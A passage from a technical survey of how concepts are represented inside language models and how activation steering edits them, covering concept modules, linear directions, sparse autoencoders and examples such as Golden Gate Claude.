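Plain subtraction makes "breakpoints" the likeliest word. Madsen and colleagues saw this happen with a concept for academic and commercial publishing, where suppression promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". They solved it with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

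new logit = old logit − strength × ReLU(*e* · *w*)

This formula lowers the same tokens by the same amounts at every position, whether or not the concept is active, much like a weighted list of discouraged words. Suppressing "formal tone" would make "purchase" less likely even in the fixed phrase "purchase order". The penalty on the logits would not reduce formality expressed through sentence structure, with no typically formal words. Only the negative addition in the earlier layers could affect it.

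### The steering scores

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and Mistral Small rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and from 0 to 2 for text quality. The harmonic mean of the two average ratings is low if either average is low.

| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
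| Pretrained | No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained | Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained | Concept direction added | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained | Concept direction added | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

On the pretrained model, steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was clearly worse. About a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, did not become active in the concept module at any steering strength. The researchers' explanation is that no direction was added during training, so the model had not learned to respond to one.

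They therefore included four short steering phases in mid-training, in which they added concept directions to the hidden states and used two further losses. One loss rewards the module for registering the added concept, and the other raises the probability of words that are unusually common in chunks with that label. Including these phases raised the concept score from 1.208 to 1.244 and quality from 0.989 to 1.139. The pretrained model's concept score was 1.072, so most of the increase seems to have come from other parts of mid-training, while the steering phases mainly improved the quality of the text.

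Even after mid-training, steering scored about the same as prompting had on the pretrained model. Mid-training also improved the model in general, so prompting might well have improved too, but the paper has no prompting score for the mid-trained model. Averaging concept and quality scores separately makes steering look slightly better than it was for a typical text. If one continuation scores 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another scores the reverse, both averages are 1, although neither text is useful. Taking the harmonic mean for each continuation before averaging lowered the steering score from 1.148 to 0.963.

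An earlier test, in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), gave a different balance between concept and quality scores. It used 100 concepts with 20 prompts each and reported 0.783 for the concept, 1.371 for quality and a harmonic mean of 0.997. The two tests used different concepts and prompts, so their scores don't show whether steering improved between February and August.

All these scores are for adding concepts, and the paper has none for suppressing them. Nguyen illustrates suppression with one prompt about a landlord who keeps a deposit. The closest thing to a measurement is in Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), where concept control lowered the share of prompts that produced harmful answers from 80 to 29 percent. But the company combined suppression with a technique that copies the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto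 the response. A model that gave this answer to every prompt would get a perfect score, so without a matching figure for harmless prompts, the result is weak evidence about suppression.

Mistral tagged the original text, named the concepts and judged the steering, so the scores have the same weakness as Korbak's, where one scorer both labelled the training data and graded the results. The figures also come from the company that developed the model, but it has released the weights and code, so other researchers can repeat the tests with a different judge.

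### What happens with scale

Many researchers expect interpretable models to be less capable. On seven benchmarks, the Steerling base model averaged 51.6 percent. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8 percent, so Steerling's average was roughly 10 percent lower in relative terms. The best of the six, OLMo 2 7B, averaged 67.3 percent. The gap was wider after instruction tuning. Steerling then averaged 33.6 percent on a different set of six benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged 45.4 percent.

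Those models also had different training data, so the gaps don't measure how much the concept module reduces performance. To measure that, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the module on the same data. The models with the module improved slightly faster as compute increased. The researchers think this is mostly because the module is far too big for the smallest models. At 10 million parameters, it makes up 89 percent of the model, compared with only about 4 percent in Steerling. The comparison is good evidence that the performance loss does not grow quickly with compute. However, Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these models, and the comparison has no 8-billion-parameter model without the module.

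The researchers also measured whether the concepts themselves improve with scale. Two of their measures matter most for control:

- Concept contribution is the share of a logit that comes from the known and unknown parts, with each part counted by its absolute size. The mid-trained Steerling scored 0.876.
- Label alignment is a rating of how well the tokens that a concept's embedding promotes match its name. Steerling averaged 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match with many unrelated tokens and 4 means a mostly good match.

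Both improved with compute in the small models, as did the concept and independence losses. Compute alone predicted these results with an R² between 0.49 and 0.75. A formula that treated model size and amount of data separately fitted better, with an R² between 0.62 and 0.94.

The compute-only formula predicted a contribution of 0.915 and an alignment of 3.87 for Steerling, both a little too high. The independence loss, where lower is better, was harder to predict. The actual value was 1.55, while the compute-only formula predicted 2.16 and the formula that fitted the small models better predicted 0.62. The loss had risen sharply during the last third of pretraining, and it rose again to 2.86 after instruction tuning. A larger model may well have clearer concepts on average, but later training can partly undo this.

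The concept loss of 0.002 is low largely because it is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk in its own evaluation. At that rate, a predictor that gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2 percent for detecting known concepts, which is roughly the chance that text with a concept gets a higher activation than text without it.

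### What the exact decomposition guarantees

The concept contribution score combines the contributions of known and unknown concepts. In the toy example, the known concepts add 1.4 to the logit of "purchase", the unknown ones 0.4 and the leftover term 0.2, so the score is 1.8 ÷ 2.0 = 0.90. If the known concepts added 0.1 and the unknown ones 1.7, the score would still be 0.90, but only a twentieth of the logit would come from concepts a developer could name. Steerling has three times as many unknown concepts as known ones, and the reconstruction loss trains them to represent everything the labels don't cover. A high score therefore doesn't show that the labelled concepts contribute most of the logit.

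The leftover term also weakens the bottleneck. It contains whatever the other two parts lack, and Steerling keeps it when generating text, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. Without steering, the model's output is the same as if the split had never happened. Someone could replace the known activations with random numbers, and the leftover term would absorb the difference.

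Recalculating the leftover term can undo an edit. Suppose a developer sets "formal tone" to zero in the first table and then recalculates the leftover term as *h* minus the other parts. The leftover term becomes (0.1, 0.9), and the logits return to 2.0 and 0.5. The edit works only if she keeps the old leftover term. The gated subtraction avoids this problem by changing the logits after the parts have been added up.

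During training the sum does not always match, because teacher forcing can replace the known or unknown part and dropout randomly removes some of the leftover term, at a rate of 10 percent in pretraining and 30 percent afterwards. This creates training pressure to put useful information into the concept parts.

In an earlier version of the design, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, rebuilt the hidden state from the known and unknown parts alone, so every prediction had to pass through them. Madsen and colleagues compared the two versions in a smaller model and kept the leftover term because removing it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guide Labs also reports that removing the term from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that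 the concept parts hold most of what those tasks need, though much of it could be in the unknown part.

Even a true bottleneck would explain only the last step. The table shows that "formal tone" added 0.8 to "purchase", but not why its activation was 0.8, which depends on 32 layers of ordinary transformer computation. Steering takes place in those layers, where an added direction can change the activations of other concepts on its way to the output. Each word the model fills in then affects the others. The decomposition therefore can't predict the logits that steering will produce, though it can describe them exactly once the model has computed them.

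### Labels without causal force

A more basic objection is that training on concept labels may only teach a model to label concepts. The model could compute an accurate formality score but produce formal text without using it. The score would then be only a probe built into the model. This is a real possibility in Steerling, because its leftover term would keep the output the same whatever the known activations were.

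The best reply is that adding the embeddings to the pretrained model raised the average concept score from 0.033 to 1.072 before any training on steering. No loss had directly linked the embeddings to particular words by then, yet their label alignment was already 3.73. Many of the embeddings can therefore cause the model to write about their concepts, even though no one fitted them to do so.

This shows that the directions can influence the text, but not that the model relies on them without steering. Adding any vector that aligns with the output rows for "lease" and "tenant" will make those words more likely. The concepts that never became active in the module also fit this objection fairly well. Later steering results can't show whether the model relies on the directions, because by then training had directly rewarded it for responding to steering. Interchange interventions on the known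 activations, with the other parts held fixed, would be a better test.

### Choosing the direction before training

Steerling's designers choose the concepts, and training decides where in hidden-state space their embeddings end up. Concept anchoring goes a step further and fixes the direction in advance. For example, a developer could assign formality to a direction *a* and add a loss for every hidden state *h* that comes from a text labelled formal:

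anchoring loss = 1 − cosine similarity of *h* and *a*

The loss is 0 when the hidden state points along *a* and 1 when it is perpendicular. A second term can push the hidden states of texts without the label away from *a*. The rest of the model learns to work with this arrangement, and the developer knows from the start which direction to monitor or remove.

Work on this is still small in scale. One suitable test case is a small network that compresses and reconstructs colours, with "red" anchored to one axis. People agree on what red is, and a researcher can delete the axis and measure the error for every other colour. But orange is partly red, so if the network represents similar colours in similar directions, deleting the red axis will also worsen its reconstruction of orange.

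Formality probably has many such neighbours, including politeness, legal language and the writer's age. With anchoring, a developer would know where to find formality, but she would still have to check what else that direction represents. She would also have to check whether the network represents formality in other directions, since the loss doesn't prevent this.

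## Finding concepts in a model trained without labels

Concept modules and anchoring both start with a predefined list of concepts. Most language models train on plain text without such a list, so researchers look for the concepts afterwards. They have to estimate vectors that a model trained with labels would hold as parameters, and they often can't be sure that only one vector fits a given concept.

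### How prediction can produce a direction

Keeping track of formality helps a model predict the next word, but that doesn't explain why it would encode formality along a single direction. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) derives an explanation from the last step of the computation. It treats every word as a set of yes-or-no concepts, some of which are determined by the context. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to royalty but leaves its gender open.

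The model's log-odds for "queen" over "king" are the difference between two logits. With *h* for the final hidden state and *w* for a word's row in the output table:

log(p(queen) ÷ p(king)) = *h* · (*w*(queen) − *w*(king))

If gender is independent of every other concept in the training text, a well-trained model gives "queen" over "king" the same log-odds as "woman" over "man" in any context that doesn't determine gender. The row differences *w*(queen) − *w*(king) and *w*(woman) − *w*(man) therefore have the same dot product with the vector *h* of every such context, so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of those vectors.

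When the context settles gender, the model has to lower the probability of the wrong word towards zero, which amounts to separating two classes. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then turns the row differences of all such word pairs towards one shared direction. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, with the hidden states held fixed. Directions also emerged in simulations that didn't meet the independence condition, and LLaMA-2 matched some of the theory's predictions. Ordinary next-word training can therefore produce concept directions, at least at the output.

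### The linear representation hypothesis

In 2013, long before researchers could explain the pattern, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of an early language model, "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman". Adding a gender vector ("woman" minus "man") to "king" therefore gave a vector near "queen". The result was less general than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that one popular set of word vectors solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30 percent in a larger one.

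Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three things people meant by calling a concept "linear":

- Pairs of words that differ only in the concept all differ along the same direction.
- A linear probe can measure the concept.
- Adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They define the first precisely. A concept has a direction *u* in the output table if, for every pair that differs only in that concept, the row difference is a positive multiple of *u*:

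*w*(queen) − *w*(king) = α × *u*, with α > 0

The second property follows because the log-odds for "queen" over "king" become α × (*h* · *u*), which is a linear function of the hidden state *h*. The third property requires a second vector *v* such that *v* · *u* is positive and *v* · *u*′ is zero for every concept *u*′ that can vary independently of *u*.

The vector used to measure a concept in the hidden state can be quite different from the vector that changes only that concept when added. Suppose formal words differ from their informal counterparts by (1, 1), and French words differ from English ones by (1, 0). The model's log-odds for formality are then *h* · (1, 1), where *h* is the hidden state. But adding (1, 1) to *h* raises the log-odds for formality by 2 and those for French by 1, so the text also becomes more likely to be French. Adding (0, 1) raises the log-odds for formality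 by 1 and doesn't affect the language.

Park and colleagues get *v* from *u* by multiplying *u* by the inverse covariance of the output rows, which corrects for directions along which the whole vocabulary varies a lot. They tested this on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including gender, plurals and several pairs of languages. Word pairs lined up with a shared direction for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the gender vector after the words "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen".

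Angles between concept directions are harder to interpret. Training constrains only the probabilities, and different vectors can give the same probabilities. In the example, one could replace the row differences (1, 1) and (1, 0) with (0, 1) and (1, 0), and adjust every hidden state to match. Every prediction would stay the same, but the angle between formality and French would change from 45 to 90 degrees. Parallel differences would stay parallel. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

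Lee and colleagues also distinguish the strong claim that models represent all features as directions from the weak claim that they represent some features that way. Counterexamples can refute the strong claim, but the weak one is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that a failed feature wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating each claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset, with a tolerance for error. They also ask researchers to specify whether they are claiming that a linear map can read the feature or that the model uses it. Showing that the model uses it requires the causal tests.

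### More concepts than dimensions

If every concept had a direction perpendicular to all the others, a model could hold no more concepts than its hidden state has entries. The superposition hypothesis is that models exceed this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A hidden state is then a sum over many possible features, most of them inactive:

*h* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ

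Here *f* is a feature's direction, *a* is how active the feature is, and *m* is much larger than the number of dimensions.

The price is interference. Take three features, "formal", "medical" and "humorous", in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. Reading each feature by multiplying the hidden state by its direction gives:

| Active features | formal | medical | humorous |
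|---|---|---|---|
| formal | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| formal and medical | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the model can recover it by discarding the negative readings. When two are active, each appears half as strong as it is. When all three are active, their directions cancel, so the hidden state is the same as for a text with none of them. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

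Interference is much smaller in real models. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√*d*, which is about 0.02 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each feature must be linearly recoverable. But small overlaps matter for control, because adding one feature's direction slightly changes the reading of many others.

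### Directions from contrasting examples

Wehner and colleagues sort the methods for finding a concept into three families. The first compares the hidden states of inputs that do and don't contain the concept. The second searches for a change to the hidden states that produces the desired outputs, much as soft prompt tuning does at the input. The third learns a set of features first, and people then work out what each one represents.

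The simplest method is the difference of means, which belongs to the first family. Suppose a researcher writes two messages, each in a formal and an informal version, and records one hidden state for each:

| Message | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a ticket | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Asking for a refund | (3, 4) | (2, 2) |

1. Average the formal states: (2, 3).
2. Average the informal states: (1, 1).
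3. Subtract the second average from the first: (1, 2).

The result is the direction from informal to formal. Adding it to the informal ticket message at (0, 0) gives (1, 2), the position of the formal version. The change of subject moves both versions by (2, 2), but it cancels because each subject appears once in the formal group and once in the informal group. If all the formal messages were about refunds and all the informal ones about tickets, the difference would be (3, 4), and most of it would be due to the subject.

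A linear probe trained on these four states, with no limit on its weights, moves towards a different direction, (−1, 1), which separates the two classes by the widest margin. Both formal states score 1 along it and both informal ones score 0. Along (1, 2), the difference of means, the formal ticket message scores 5 and the informal refund message scores 6, which puts them in the wrong order. The probe is better at recognising formality because its score doesn't depend on the subject. But adding its weights to (0, 0) gives (−1, 1), which matches neither the formal nor the informal version of any message.

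Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. For the four states, that direction is about (1, 1.3), which is closer to the change of subject than to the change in formality. The method recovers (1, 2) when applied to the formal-minus-informal differences without first subtracting their average. It does not determine the sign of the direction, so someone has to check which end is formal.

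With real data, the examples also differ in ways nobody intended. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tried to reduce this noise by keeping only the autoencoder features that differed most between the two sets of examples. For most of the six concepts tested on Llama-3.1-8B, this improved steering with both the difference of means and the probe. But they tried four settings on 50 prompts per concept and used the best one in the comparison, so small gains could easily be due to chance.

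### Which token and which layer

A prompt has a hidden state at every token and every layer, and the researcher has to choose which to use. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* that this choice matters a great deal. They asked the model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half the prompts began with a prefix that activated a concept, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage.

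All the prompts ended with the same four formatting tokens, which introduce the model's reply. The researchers could steer Llama-3.1-8B towards 74.5 percent of the fears they tested using vectors from the first of these tokens, but only 10.3 percent using vectors from the third. For moods, the third token worked better, at 99.0 percent compared with 72.5 percent for the first. A researcher who had tried only the third token could have concluded that the model had no usable representation of most fears.

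Their method uses attention to the prefix as a sign of where the concept is active:

1. At each layer, measure how much attention each of the four tokens pays to the prefix, and use the token with the highest value.
2. Train a model to predict this attention from the hidden state, instead of a label of 1 for prompts with the prefix and 0 for those without. A prompt in which the prefix had little influence then counts for less.
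3. Steer only the layers where attention to the prefix is higher than chance would explain, according to a test on shuffled data.

Of 512 concepts, the researchers could steer 49.3 percent with the token that earlier researchers had used and 61.3 percent with the best single token. The first step alone raised the share to 78.2 percent, and all three steps together raised it to about 95 percent.

That is a big improvement, and it shows how much an estimate can depend on details unrelated to the concept. But the prefix is an instruction to play a role, so the vector may encode playing someone afraid of marriage more than fear of marriage itself.

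### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far require someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder looks for many features at once, without being told what they are. It has an encoder that turns a hidden state *h* into feature activations *z*, and a decoder that rebuilds the state from them:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d

The ReLU lets most features stay at zero. Each column of *W*_d is one feature's direction. Training minimises the average of:

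loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, weighted by λ. Newer versions instead limit the number of active features directly.

For example, suppose the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the state (3, 4) exactly as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, with a total activity of 7. It can also rebuild it exactly as 5 times the third, with a total activity of 5. Training favours using the third direction because the total activity is lower.

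That choice is right if the third direction is a real feature of the model. But suppose (1, 0) is "formal" and (0, 1) is "email", and the two often occur together in these proportions. The loss will still be lower with a single feature for "formal email", even if the model computes the two separately. A low loss shows that a description is compact, and researchers hope that compact descriptions match the model's own features.

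The last step is to name the features. A person or, more often, another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. A second model can then test the description by using it to predict which new texts will activate the feature.

### When one direction is not enough

Some concepts have a shape that no single direction can capture. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. In a 2025 paper, Joshua Engels and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Other researchers reported that numbers lie along a spiral when models add them, and that an older type of network represents token positions in nested layers, like an onion.

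Suppose the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Adding the difference, (−0.38, 0.78), to Monday gives Tuesday. Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is outside the circle and still closest to Thursday. Moving from each day to the next requires rotating the state rather than adding the same vector each time.

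Categories such as "animal" are also awkward, because they have no natural opposite to subtract. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a later paper by Park and others, gives each such concept its own vector and represents a set of alternatives as the corners of a shape, such as a triangle for mammal, bird and fish. The researchers estimated these vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same shapes and right angles appear practically everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them. The right angles probably appear because, as Lee and colleagues point out, even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions.

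Even a concept that does have a direction may have a slightly different one in each context. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure this as the cosine similarity α between a concept's directions in two contexts, for instance formality in emails and in recipes. In a simple linear network, they derive its value at the end of training:

α = (1 − √(ν_in × ν_out)) ÷ (1 + √(ν_in × ν_out))

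Each ν measures how strongly formality changes with the context relative to how strongly it stays the same. The first ν is for the network's inputs, and the second is for the outputs it has to learn. The two directions align perfectly if either ν is 0, and α is 0.6 if both are 0.25.

This limits how well a probe transfers. Under Yang and colleagues' assumptions, a probe that misclassifies 2.3 percent of recipes at α = 1 would misclassify about 11.5 percent at α = 0.6 and half at α = 0. Real networks are more complicated, but they found that removing nonlinear steps from Gemma 4 improved both alignment and transfer, as their theory predicts.

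Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can partly answer this objection. If a model represents the days of the week as a circle, two linear probes can still read a day's position because a circle lies in a plane, and a developer can replace one direction with two. Some representations also look nonlinear only because researchers chose the wrong labels, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found with Othello-GPT's board. Linear methods therefore remain useful for many concepts, but "one concept, one direction" is not a general rule.

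How often concepts appear together in the training text may also matter. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which linear relations appeared for pairs that often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. If this holds widely, developers will have the most trouble finding clean directions for unusual concepts, which their labels are also most likely to miss.

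### Several answers that fit the same data

In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the separate factors behind a dataset from unlabelled data without assumptions about the data or the method. Suppose, for example, that texts vary independently in formality and humour, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. Plotted on two axes, the texts form a round cloud. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities, proportional to the sum and difference of formality and humour, which are also independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. There is therefore no way to tell from the unlabelled texts which pair of axes is the original.

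Sparsity is one assumption that can settle the question. If most texts are neither formal nor funny, and few are both, the points lie mainly along the two axes and form a cross, so a rotation would be visible. Sparse autoencoders depend on this assumption and can go wrong when concepts often occur together, as in "formal email".

Researchers can also use labels to identify concepts. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) assumes that each concept is a linear function of unknown underlying factors. A researcher collects a dataset for a concept by keeping examples that seem to have it to a certain degree, possibly with some mistakes. The paper proves that *n* concepts can be recovered from *n* + 2 sufficiently varied datasets of this kind, so five would be enough for formality, humour and politeness. Recovering every underlying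 factor would generally require at least one dataset per factor, and language might have thousands of factors.

The result is encouraging for anyone who needs only a few concepts. But it assumes linearity, and the concepts become identifiable because people chose them and collected examples. It doesn't show that a search without labels would find the same concepts.

These linear properties may not be an accident of one model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, either all models that give the same probabilities have these properties or none do. The directions could still differ between models.

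### Random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover real features. They first built artificial 100-dimensional hidden states from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth kind, TopK, allows a fixed number of active features per example and recovered 43 percent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while another kind recovered 3 of the 3,200.

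For real models nobody knows the true features, so the researchers compared trained autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. In one version, the feature directions started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. On Gemma-2-2B, this version nearly matched normal training:

| Test | Trained normally | Kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
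| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in, while keeping its answer that people there speak French. If near-random directions do as well on these tests, a high score is poor evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

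"Near random" overstates how close these directions are to random, though. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given concept would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it. The rule allows training to raise that similarity above 0.6, so the directions can still learn a lot. When the directions stayed completely fixed, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Autoencoders with fixed directions still matched normally trained ones at detecting concepts with one feature, at least in some settings, so that test is the weakest of the four.

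Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a judgment of the method. TopK's better recovery also suggests that design matters. But Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which is a problem for a developer who wants to monitor or explain the model.

### Labelled embeddings and implicit concepts compared

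A developer who can use either labeled or implicit concepts is mostly choosing when to connect a vector to a name. She can do it before training by labeling every text, or afterwards from a small set of examples or a feature that someone has to interpret.

| | Labelled embedding | Implicit concept |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the concept | The developer, before training | Nobody chose it for the model; a researcher looks for it or names it later |
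| What the vector is | A parameter of the model | An estimate that depends on the examples, method, token and layer |
| Coverage | Only what is on the list | Potentially anything the model tracks, but only if the method finds it |
| Uniqueness | One stored vector per label | Several vectors may fit the same evidence |
| Link to the name | Labels on the training texts | Contrasting examples, or a description of what activates a feature |

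A stored vector is unique only within one trained model. A second training run would give the label "formal tone" a different embedding, which might capture different features of the labelled texts. Steerling-8B has both labelled concepts and a larger set that it formed without labels. Each unlabelled concept's vector is available as a parameter, but someone who wants to use it still has to find out what it means.

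## Steering outputs by changing a concept's activation

Activation steering works in the same way whether training stored a concept's vector as a parameter or a researcher estimated it afterwards.

### Adding a vector

The basic operation is one addition:

*h*′ = *h* + *a* × *v*

Here *h* is the hidden state at one layer and one token position, *v* is the concept direction, and *a* is the strength. The developer has to choose where to add the vector, how strongly, and with which sign.

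Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, added their vectors at a single layer, the twentieth of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Davarmanesh and colleagues note that other researchers steer nearly every layer. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so a vector added at layer 20 stays there through the final layer unless a later layer cancels it. If a vector is added at every layer, the hidden state contains it ten times after ten layers.

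Within a layer, researchers usually add the vector at every token position, including those of the user's request. This also changes how the model processes the request, so some researchers add the vector only at the positions after it.

Strengths from different papers can't be compared without knowing the length of *v*, because the same strength changes the activation ten times as much when *v* has length 10 as when it has length 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues give −1 to 1 as typical values, while Grant and colleagues use 2 by default and go up to 9. Steerling calculates a strength for each concept from its output table, but most researchers try a range of values and keep one that changes the text without ruining it.

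A negative strength pushes the state away from the concept, which may not be the same as removing it. If a state extends 0.5 along the formality direction, a strength of −2 takes it to −1.5, and the model may write slang rather than neutral prose.

### Three papers from 2023

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Activation Addition* that a single pair of words can be enough to steer a model. They ran GPT-2 XL on "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love" at an early layer, and added the difference to the model's hidden states while it continued a new prompt. This could make the continuation of "I hate you because" affectionate.

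Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) developed such techniques into a general approach in *Representation Engineering*. They collected many contrasting prompts for concepts such as honesty and power-seeking, and used the resulting directions to monitor and control a model.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made the vectors less dependent on any one example by averaging over hundreds of multiple-choice questions about a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each question, they took the difference between the model's activations with one answer and with the other. They also showed that steering could add to the effects of fine-tuning and system prompts in chat models.

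### Other ways to edit a hidden state

Adding a vector moves every state by the same amount, however much of the concept it already contains. A developer who wants to remove a concept can instead project its direction out. With *v* scaled to length 1:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) × *v*

Every state then has a reading of zero along *v*. To give them all a different reading *t*, she adds *t* × *v* to each one afterwards.

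Clamping does this with a feature from a sparse autoencoder. If the autoencoder gives the feature an activation of *z*, and *d* is the feature's direction in the decoder, then setting the activation to *c* gives:

*h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *z*) × *d*

This form keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the edit changes only the chosen feature's contribution.

An affine map multiplies the state by a matrix and then adds a vector:

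*h*′ = *A**h* + *b*

Steering can change the spread of a model's internal states as well as their average. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Representation Surgery, which moves the states so that their mean and covariance match those of the states produced by texts with the target concept.

Rotation turns a state towards *v* without changing its length. Write *u* for the direction of the part of *h* that is perpendicular to *v*, and φ for the angle from *u* to *h*. Turning the state by a further angle θ gives:

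*h*′ = ‖*h*‖ × (cos(φ + θ) × *u* + sin(φ + θ) × *v*)

The length of the added vector matters because transformers usually rescale a hidden state before passing it to a module. If the vector is very long, the rescaling shrinks everything else in the state.

The differences are easy to see with two states, (3, 1) and (3, 2), and formality as the second entry:

| Edit | (3, 1) becomes | (3, 2) becomes |
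|---|---|---|
| Add formality twice | (3, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Project formality out | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Set formality to 5 | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Double formality and add 3 | (3, 5) | (3, 7) |
| Rotate 30° towards formality | (2.10, 2.37) | (1.60, 3.23) |

Projecting out the concept and setting it to a fixed value both erase the difference between the two states. If one sentence should be more formal than the other, that information is lost. Rotation preserves the length but reduces the first entry, which may hold something the developer wanted to keep.

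### Golden Gate Claude

For about a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with one feature clamped. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues had found the feature with a sparse autoencoder and described it in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). It activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of the bridge.

When the researchers clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed activation and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, instead of that an AI has no physical form. When someone asked the public version how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

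The demonstration showed that clamping one feature out of millions could change the model's answers on almost any subject, including its description of itself, while its sentences stayed mostly fluent. But the clamp applied regardless of the subject, so the model brought up the bridge everywhere. The clamp also held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, which never occurs in ordinary use, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the feature does at its usual strength.

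### Conceptors

Each edit in the table uses a single direction, which might capture only part of a concept. Sentiment, for example, may show up in word choice, sentence structure and what the writer mentions. A conceptor is a matrix that covers several directions and preserves each to a different degree.

To build one, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues collect hidden states from contrasting sentences and compute *R*, the average of each state multiplied by itself as a matrix. *R* records how much the states extend in every direction. The conceptor is:

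*C* = *R*(*R* + α⁻²*I*)⁻¹

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and α is the aperture, which the researcher chooses. Along each main direction of *R*, the conceptor multiplies the state by:

γ = σ ÷ (σ + α⁻²)

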